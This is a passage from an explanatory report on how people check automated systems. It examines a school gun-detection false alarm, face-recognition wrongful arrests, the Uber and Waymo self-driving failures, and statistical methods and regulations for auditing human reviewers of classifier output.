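So 17 minutes before the police arrived, three people had agreed that there was no gun. The cancellation went to everyone who had received the alert, but as a separate text message. According to findings by Maryland's inspector general for education, reported by the Baltimore Banner, the principal had opened the alert on a phone, watched the video and enlarged the picture, but didn't notice the cancellation until after the police had cleared the grounds.

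The warning also became more definite as it was passed on. The software had flagged something that might be a gun, but the officers were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". They handcuffed and searched Allen. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, he and three friends allege that the officers had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*.

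The district has people check alerts so that false alarms don't reach the police, but this one did. The district and the company both defended the system at first. In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, the superintendent says the program "did what it was supposed to do", and Omnilert says its system "operated as designed". That fairly describes the software, which is meant to flag anything that could be a gun, and the staff who cancelled the alert.

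False alarms are normal for this system. Of the thousands of alerts it had sent since 2023, fewer than 1% needed a police response. According to the lawsuit, the Kenwood alert had a confidence score of 90%. If other alerts had similar scores, the score is a poor guide to whether police should come. The safety staff's verdict was the useful information, but the district sent the unchecked alert to 15 people, ten of them in the police department, and relied on each to notice the later message.

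Afterwards, the district retrained its administrators and told them to contact the head of school safety directly if they had concerns. The inspector general recommended training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and using the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and the district agreed. It had said that principals were trained before the system went live, but it couldn't produce attendance records. By November 2026, Omnilert had apologised to the students and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The district was still using the software in all its schools, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

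More training may help, but it still depends on a frightened principal remembering the procedure. Charles County, also in Maryland, sends Omnilert's alerts only to its security team, which contacts principals when it needs to know who a student is. That would have stopped the sequence of events at Kenwood. However, a principal would hear about a real gun a minute or two later, and that delay might matter.

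A phone call would have worked too. If the station had called the safety office to ask whether the alert was still active, as Roseville's police ask whether a car is still wanted, it would have learned that staff had cancelled the alert 11 minutes before the principal's report. The call would have worked even if, as the students say, the principal overrode the cancellation instead of missing it.

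### A witness who sees the software's choice

The check at Kenwood produced the right answer, but in several wrongful arrests after face recognition, police used a check that was likely to repeat the machine's mistake.

Police usually start with a picture of the criminal, often from a security camera. Face recognition software compares it with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. Detectives may then put one of those people in a photo lineup, alongside several people they don't suspect, and ask a witness to pick out the criminal. A lineup is meant to test a suspicion based on evidence other than the suspect's looks. When the software chose the suspect because he looks like the criminal, a witness may well pick him even if he is innocent.

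An invented example shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose police hold 100 lineups, and the suspect is guilty in 20 of them. Witnesses pick out 60% of guilty suspects, 40% of innocent lookalikes, and 5% of innocent suspects who came to police attention for reasons other than their looks.

| How police found the suspect | Guilty suspects picked | Innocent suspects picked | Chance that a suspect who is picked is guilty |
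|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence other than appearance | 12 | 4 | 75% |
| Face recognition | 12 | 32 | 27% |

The witness's identification raises the chance of guilt from 20% to 75% when the suspect was found through another kind of evidence, but only to 27% when the suspect was found through face recognition. A jury would hear the same confident identification in both cases.

Christopher Gatlin spent about 17 months in jail after a lineup of this kind. Biometric Update's *Amazon Rekognition faces scrutiny in false arrest lawsuit* describes the case from court records. In December 2020, attackers left a security guard with a brain injury at a railway station near St. Louis. Police had a blurred picture of one attacker, taken from above, in which a hood and a medical mask covered parts of his forehead and face. They used a system to search more than 250,000 police photographs for a match. It returned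 Gatlin as one of several candidates, though nothing else had connected him to the attack.

The guard had repeatedly told police that he couldn't remember his attackers. Eight months after the attack, officers showed him six photographs. Body-camera video shows him favouring another man's photograph, then wavering, and choosing Gatlin's after an officer encouraged him to think about complexion and clothing. A judge later threw out the identification, and the charges ended in March 2024. The resemblance was only part of the problem, because a witness with almost no memory of the attack could have made a false identification under an officer's prompting even if no software had been used. But Gatlin's photograph would probably not have been among the six without the software.

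Detroit agreed to stricter rules in June 2024 to settle a lawsuit by Robert Williams. Its police had wrongly arrested him as a shoplifter after a match with a blurred image and held him for 30 hours, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Williams v. City of Detroit*. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented him, calls the practice a "rigged lineup". ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) sets out the main rules:

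- Police may not hold a lineup on the strength of a face match alone. They need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime.
- A face match plus a lineup identification is never enough for an arrest warrant. The detective must document other evidence, and two supervisors must approve the request.
- The lineup must use a different photograph from the one the software matched. Witnesses see one photograph at a time, don't hear about the match, and state how confident they are.
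- Analysts must record the quality of the original picture, and how many other photographs of the same person were in the database but didn't come up as a match.

The last rule lets police check whether the software matches a man consistently across his photographs. If the database holds six photographs of him and the software returned only one, the resemblance may come from the lighting or angle of that picture. Using a different photograph in the lineup helps for the same reason. Neither rule does much to protect an innocent man who really looks like the criminal, so the requirement for other evidence is the most important.

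Requiring extra sign-offs is a weaker safeguard than requiring other evidence, because three people who approve the same match have no more evidence than one. *It didn't make sense at all* (Michigan Public, 2024) reports that Detroit's police say they introduced a policy with three independent sign-offs after Williams's arrest. A woman later said that the police had wrongly charged her with carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. Fortune (2024) reports that the police chief responded by requiring evidence from outside facial recognition.

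The Detroit rules don't apply elsewhere. In July 2025, armed agents arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee for bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota, about 1,200 miles away. She spent nearly six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. Her lawsuit, as described in Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, alleges that no witness had identified her and that the detective relied on a face match without corroborating it. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* reports that police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match and declined to bring charges. The lawsuit also alleges that her travel and financial records showed she was in Tennessee at the time. If so, checking them before seeking a warrant would have prevented the arrest.

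Sometimes the person checking a match already has independent evidence against it but dismisses that evidence. In September 2023, facial recognition software at a casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned. Killinger had a driver's licence with his photograph and a different name, but the officer arrested him anyway. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer suspected Killinger of conspiring with someone at the state's motor vehicle department. This looks like an extreme case of automation bias. The officer testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened.

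Courts may now make such arrests more expensive for police. On 6 November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky allowed a man to sue the detective who had him arrested for cheque fraud. The man had shown that he wasn't at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes the judge as saying the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective's department, like many others, already treated face matches only as leads, so the rule was not new to him.

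Researchers and campaigners know of at least 16 wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a face match. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches, and the count may leave out people who never found out that software led the police to them.

### Five seconds in Tempe

A detective has days to look for other evidence, but the operator of a self-driving test car may have a few seconds. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's own driving software, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US transport safety board's report, traces how the software classified the woman:

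| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not into the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between none and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | None, but partly in the car's lane |
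| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors had detected the pedestrian in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been. Someone who is three metres from the car's lane and then two metres from it is moving towards it. If the software treats the second sighting as a new object, it has only one position and can't work out any movement. The software also wasn't designed to expect pedestrians to cross the road away from a crossing, although Uber trained its operators to watch for people doing so.

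The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any hard braking, because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car didn't alert the operator when the delay began. After that second, the software could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits. Uber had designed it to respond in that situation by sounding an alert and slowing the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

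The car hit the woman at 39 mph. If it had braked at the software's limit as soon as the software recognised the emergency, and the braking had built up as fast as Uber later allowed, it would have hit her at roughly 23 mph. That might not have saved her, but it would have given her a better chance.

Uber's main safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and start responding. That was enough time only for someone already watching the road, because anyone else first had to look up and work out what was happening.

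The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor management of safety as a contributing factor. The operator had driven the route 73 times with the software in control. The NTSB points out that people are very poor at watching an automatic system for rare failures. Uber had made the job harder by cutting the crew of each car from two to one about five months before the crash. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely reviewed the video.

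Uber had also switched off a safeguard that didn't depend on anyone's attention, the Volvo's own emergency braking. Uber disabled it while its software was driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so real results might have been worse, but in a separate British test on a closed track, the car also either avoided a dummy or slowed considerably.

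Leaving Volvo's emergency braking on would therefore probably have interrupted the sequence of events that led to the crash. After the crash, Uber changed the radar frequency and left Volvo's system on. It also removed the one-second delay and kept the record of an object's movement when its classification changed. It put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that raised an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds. The company reported no increase in false emergency braking, although it was now testing at no more than 25 mph.

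### When stopping is dangerous too

A driverless taxi has no operator to take over, so it needs another fallback. Arizona's rules require a car without anyone inside to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" if its driving system fails, for example by coming to a complete stop. A car can also slow down when recognition is uncertain, which gives its system more time to classify the scene. Some companies have remote staff who can view a confusing scene through the car's cameras and send guidance.

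Slowing and stopping are the car's version of rejection. On a quiet street, this may only annoy a passenger and cause a short queue. It is more serious if the car stops in front of a fire engine. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Waymo's cars have repeatedly blocked emergency vehicles in San Francisco. Many cars can also need help at the same time. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions Waymo's taxis shutting down during a power cut. If dark traffic lights confuse one car, they will probably confuse hundreds, and remote staff can't answer them all at once.

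Stopping on a freeway is itself hazardous. A driver travelling at 65 mph needs about 100 metres to stop behind a stationary car, assuming 1.5 seconds to react and firm braking. Remote help is also of little use for an immediate hazard. If a worker takes ten seconds to answer, a car at 65 mph travels 290 metres in that time.

Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides across the United States in November 2026 because its cars had kept going when they should have stopped or turned off the road. On 5 November, three of them drove into a closed construction area near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned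 the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo suspended the service in its other freeway markets too. The company says that the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

This was Waymo's second pause of freeway rides that year. It had stopped them in May after similar incidents, recalled more than 3,800 cars in June and resumed in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The earlier fix evidently didn't cover every kind of closure. Slowing down when unsure can't help if the car doesn't recognise the closure.

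The ban removes the risk on California's freeways for now, and the state wants proof that the cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lets them return. Waymo is testing on freeways elsewhere with specialists behind the wheel, who will face the same difficulty staying alert as Uber's operator did. A live list of closed lanes from the highway authority could have prevented the incident near Burlingame, because the car wouldn't have had to recognise cones and signs. It would have helped less in San Francisco, since patrol cars can start slowing traffic anywhere at short notice.

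## How can an operator show that the safeguards work?

To show that its safeguards work, an operator has to measure what happens after the classifier gives its answer, and look for mistakes that nobody has reported. Inspectors who confirmed only that a human check existed would have passed both Baltimore County, whose safety staff checked the alert about Taki Allen within two minutes, and Uber, which had a person behind the wheel of its test car.

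### Why accuracy isn't enough

In an invented example, a city's cameras photograph 1,000,000 drivers a month, 5,000 of whom are holding a phone. The software flags 12,000 images, 4,000 of which show a driver holding a phone, and discards the rest. Reviewers approve fines for 3,800 of the 4,000 flagged offenders and, by mistake, for 40 of the 8,000 flagged drivers who are innocent.

The software is right about 991,000 images, so its accuracy is 99.1%. A program that never flagged anyone would be right about 995,000 and would be useless. The accuracy would also still be 99.1% if the reviewers began to rush and approved fines for 800 innocent drivers instead of 40. The city therefore needs figures for the whole process:

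| Measure | In the example | How the city can find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful fines (escaped errors) | 40 a month | Recheck a random sample of fines |
| Missed offences (escaped errors) | 1,200 a month | Recheck random samples of discarded images |
| Share sent to review | 1.2% of images | Count them |
| Reviewers' misses | 5% of the phones they see | Plant test cases |
| Reviewers' false alarms | 0.5% of the harmless images they see | Plant test cases |
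| Delay | 1 day from photograph to decision | Compare the recorded times |
| Backlog | 400 images waiting each morning | Count them |
| Time to undo an error | 30 days from fine to refund | Follow each cancelled fine |

The measured delay in correcting an error depends on which event the city counts as the end. At Kenwood High School, the delay was two minutes if it ended when the staff cancelled the alert, but longer than the 19 minutes the police took to arrive if it ended when the principal learned of the cancellation. Averages can also mislead, since an average of 30 days to undo an error may include someone who lost a licence and waited six months.

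### Rechecking cases that nobody questioned

Each month the city could draw 3,000 images at random from the 988,000 that the software discarded and have someone look at them. At ten seconds each, this takes a little over eight hours.

If a share *p* of the discarded images show an offence, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is roughly e^(−*np*).

If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* cases falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. An operator who finds no errors in *n* cases can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 / *n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If 3,000 images show no errors, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. One error in the sample would raise the limit to about 1 in 630, and three errors would raise it to about 1 in 390.

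A rate of 1 in 1,000 among 988,000 images would mean 988 missed offences a month, about a quarter as many as the software catches. The limit assumes that the person rechecking the images never misses a phone. If that person notices only 80% of phones, the limit rises to 1 in 800.

A good overall result can hide one bad camera. If the city has 100 cameras, each contributes about 30 images to the sample, and finding no errors in 30 images shows only that the camera's error rate is probably below 10%. To be as sure about each camera as about the whole network, the city would have to check 3,000 images from each one. It would probably do better to rotate larger samples among the cameras, starting with any it has recently repaired or moved.

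The city should sample fines and reviewers' rejections as well. The people who recheck them shouldn't know what the first reviewers decided, or they may just agree. The city also has to keep some discarded images long enough to check them, as Victoria's privacy rules allow.

### Estimating the errors that two readers missed

An operator can estimate the number of hidden errors by having two people check the same cases separately. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark one catch, release it, and count how many fish in a second catch have marks.

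Suppose Ruth and Tom recheck a batch of number plate readings. Ruth finds 80 errors, Tom finds 60, and 48 are on both lists. Tom found 48 of Ruth's 80, or 60%. If he also found 60% of all the errors in the batch, his 60 imply a total of 100:

estimated total = 80 × 60 / 48 = 100.

Between them they found 80 + 60 − 48 = 92 errors, so about eight remain.

This works only if Tom is just as likely to find the errors Ruth missed as the ones she found. Usually he is less likely to find the ones she missed, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose there are 200 errors, half of them easy and half hard, and each reader finds 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Each finds 110, with 85 in common, and the formula gives 110 × 110 / 85, or about 142. If another 40 errors were on images too dark for anyone to read, neither list would change and the estimate would still be 142.

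The estimate is therefore too low when both readers tend to miss the same errors. It can be too high if the readers have different strengths, for example if one is good at spotting wrong letters and the other wrong digits, because their lists then overlap less. Giving one reader extra information, such as a second photograph of the car, helps reveal errors that both would otherwise miss.

Complaints can take the place of one reader. Suppose a state rechecks a random sample of its fines, finds 40 that were wrong, and discovers that ten of those drivers had already complained. This suggests that about a quarter of wrongly fined drivers complain, so 200 successful complaints would imply about 800 wrongful fines. Because the sample contains only 40 wrongful fines, the true number could be anywhere from about 500 to 1,400, but even this rough estimate is far more informative than Western Australia's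 appeal figures. The state would still miss mistakes that its auditors can't see in a photograph, such as a fine for someone with a medical exemption.

### Planting test cases

An operator can learn little from random samples about how well reviewers catch something extremely rare. Hardly any airline passengers carry bombs, so an airport could watch a screener for years without learning whether that person would notice one.

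Many countries therefore require airports to use threat image projection (TIP). The system inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, typically in 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who spots the threat presses a button and immediately learns that it was a test. If the screener misses it, the system notifies them. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

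A month may be too short to judge one screener. A screener who finds 40 of 50 planted threats scores 80%, but their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. With 400 tests, the margin of error shrinks to about four percentage points either way.

It is less clear that TIP helps screeners find real weapons. Airports can't count the real weapons that screeners miss, and they have used TIP mainly for training and monitoring. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* treats better detection as a possible further benefit. Planted targets mainly help people find similar targets, so a library full of handgun images might do little to help screeners detect explosives.

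Planted images can also be too easy to recognise. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated a representative sample of images and reported visible artefacts in 24% of them. A screener who always spots those images and finds 70% of the realistic ones would score 77%, which overstates how well they detect realistic threats.

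Even imperfect TIP scores could help an airport decide how long a screener should work before taking a break or changing tasks. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study of TIP data in which screeners' detection rate dropped by 2% after ten minutes when workload was high, then fell faster as the shift went on.

The city with the phone cameras could test its reviewers by mixing old images, whose correct answers it already knows, into their work. To estimate *m*, the chance that a reviewer misses a mistake by the software, it should include images that the software got wrong, such as a glasses case scored as a phone. Clear photographs of phones alone would test only whether reviewers can recognise a phone.

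The system has to remove each test before anyone outside the review team can act on it. This is easy when the test is a fine that hasn't gone out yet. But a fake stolen-car alert on a patrol car's screen could lead to a real stop, so police should test their dispatchers on a separate channel.

### When the cameras, the weather or the software change

A good test result may no longer hold months later. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns that tests on old data and fixed benchmarks can't predict how a medical device will behave in changing conditions. It calls such changes data drift. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* lists causes including new clinical practices, different patients and changes in the data a device receives.

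Road cameras have their own versions of these problems, and some leave traces in figures the city already collects:

| Change | What the city may notice first |
|---|---|
| A dirty or replaced camera | One camera flags many more or fewer images than its neighbours |
| Fog or low sun | Scores fall at many cameras on the same day |
| Different drivers, such as summer tourists | Reviewers reject a different share of flagged images |
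| New software | The answers change on a stored set of test images |

The city's software flags about 400 images a day. If the daily count varied only by chance, it would nearly always be between 340 and 460. Real traffic varies more than that, so the city should base its limits on data from past months, with separate limits for weekdays and weekends.

Some failures leave all of these figures unchanged, as when the sorting office's machine misread a customer's new envelopes with high confidence scores, so the random samples have to continue even when every chart looks normal. Before installing new software, the city should run the old and new versions on the same images and check the threshold again, because a score of 0.9 may mean something different in the new version. It also needs a record of which version each camera uses. Victoria didn't always have one.

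Measurements are of little use if nobody acts on them. After a bad result, a manager who needs the fines to keep going out can always find a reason to wait another month. It is safer to write the rules beforehand. Suppose the city rechecks 300 fines every month and normally finds that 1% are wrong:

| Wrongful fines among the 300 | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | Continue |
| 8 to 14 | Raise the threshold for flagging, and have two people review each case |
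| 15 or more | Stop issuing fines, and recheck all of the past month's |

If the true rate stays at 1%, a check will find eight or more wrongful fines by chance only about once in seven years. If the rate rises to 4%, the next check has about a 90% chance of finding eight or more. A stricter limit of five would detect smaller problems, but it would also raise a false alarm every five or six months, and the staff might learn to ignore the alarms.

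Operators also need a plan for stopping the system. The city can stop issuing fines with little harm beyond letting some offenders go, but a hospital that has replaced half of its mammogram readers with software can't switch it off unless it can find radiologists to take over. Before restarting, operators should test the system in the conditions that caused the trouble. Waymo resumed its freeway rides after a recall and had to pause them again four months later.

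### How ten bad days become forty

Suppose the city's reviewers can check 500 images a day and normally receive 400. Then low winter sun lowers the software's confidence on many windscreens, and for ten days it sends them 800 images a day.

| Day | Images received that day | Extra images waiting | Time needed to clear them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 800 | 1,500 | 3 days |
| 10 | 800 | 3,000 | 6 days |
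| 20 | 400 | 2,000 | 4 days |
| 30 | 400 | 1,000 | 2 days |
| 40 | 400 | 0 | None |

The last column applies only if reviewers work solely on the waiting images. In practice, new images keep arriving, so reviewers have time for only 100 old ones a day and the backlog takes 30 days to clear.

The backlog depends heavily on spare capacity. If the city had saved money by hiring only enough people to check 420 images a day, the backlog would have reached 3,800 and taken another 190 days to clear. The annual figures could still have looked acceptable, because the team would have had enough hours for an average day.

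If the city made reviewers work faster, they would probably miss more, as the airport screeners did under high workload. The city can instead delete the oldest or least certain cases and accept that some offenders will escape. A hospital can't delete mammograms, so it needs extra readers on call. In a school, a check has to finish before the police set out, so even a five-minute queue may make it useless. An operator should therefore test its review team with a sudden surge as well as a normal day's work.

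### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. They need to be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The supplier must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since clinicians in one experiment followed wrong advice even after a warning.

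A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition on street cameras. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for systems used in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. A country could therefore exempt its police, whose mistakes with face recognition can put innocent people in jail.

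The law's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows the two people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. The same resemblance may fool both of them, so Detroit's requirement for evidence other than the face match gives better protection.

None of these duties apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which the Commission had proposed in late 2025, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are:

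| System | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, including biometrics and some police work | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems already in use by public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Other high-risk systems already on the market | Only if their design changes significantly |

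The original date for listed uses was 2 August 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed, so companies shouldn't expect another delay if the standards are late again. The last row leaves a large gap, because a private company that installs a face recognition system before December 2027 may never have to meet the new duties if the system's design stays much the same.

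Article 14 sets no limit on how many mistakes a reviewer may miss. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests that range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course, but an operator needs an experiment, such as planting wrong answers, to find out whether staff would press the button in time. The 2026 amendments also removed the duty to follow an official template for monitoring plans, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), but the people who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent.

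### What American rules require of medical devices

The US FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled medical devices by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The rules for all medical devices require reports of adverse events, meaning harm or malfunctions that come to light, but these reports do little to reveal misses that nobody notices. If software clears a mammogram and the woman develops cancer a year later, her doctors may never connect the cancer to the software's result.

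In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA advised that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan", HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* reports. The plan would describe how the company collects data, detects changes in performance and corrects them, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*. FDA guidance isn't binding, and this one is still a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency made finishing it a priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

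The rules on software updates are more developed. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective. A hospital still needs to know when an update arrives, because a new version may require a different threshold or give its radiologists more to review.

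American regulators and politicians haven't settled how much monitoring the law should require. Congress has told the FDA to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee devices after they go into use. Some companies and experts think the agency's current powers are enough. For generative AI, the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Patients could then get useful devices sooner, but some would face errors that a longer trial might have revealed, so the monitoring would have to find those errors quickly.

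### Can an oversight rule do harm?

Ben Green (2021), who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He says people are mostly unable to do the job the rules assign them, so the rules make faulty algorithms look acceptable and create a false sense of security. Agencies and vendors can then avoid responsibility by blaming the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

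Green proposes instead that before a government agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that using one is appropriate and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the agency's case through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

An article in The Parliament Magazine defends human oversight but argues that the law should require tests of it. It notes that drivers have successfully taken over from self-driving cars and that British child welfare experts have corrected bad algorithmic advice. It also describes an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after being told how the algorithm worked. Its disagreement with Green is narrower than it first appears, since both call for evidence that the people overseeing a system can do the job.

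Green is right that the presence of a reviewer proves very little, and Uber's crash in Tempe shows how easily the person at the controls can be blamed. But people can sometimes oversee machines effectively. Without Queensland's reviewers, for example, a great many innocent drivers would have been fined.

An agency can test its reviewers by counting how many planted phones they miss, but it can't score their judgement in the same way when people disagree about the right answer, such as whether a blurred match justifies questioning someone. An agency that runs its own tests also has a reason to make them easy. Outside auditors could instead choose the cases and publish the results, including how often reviewers missed the machine's mistakes.
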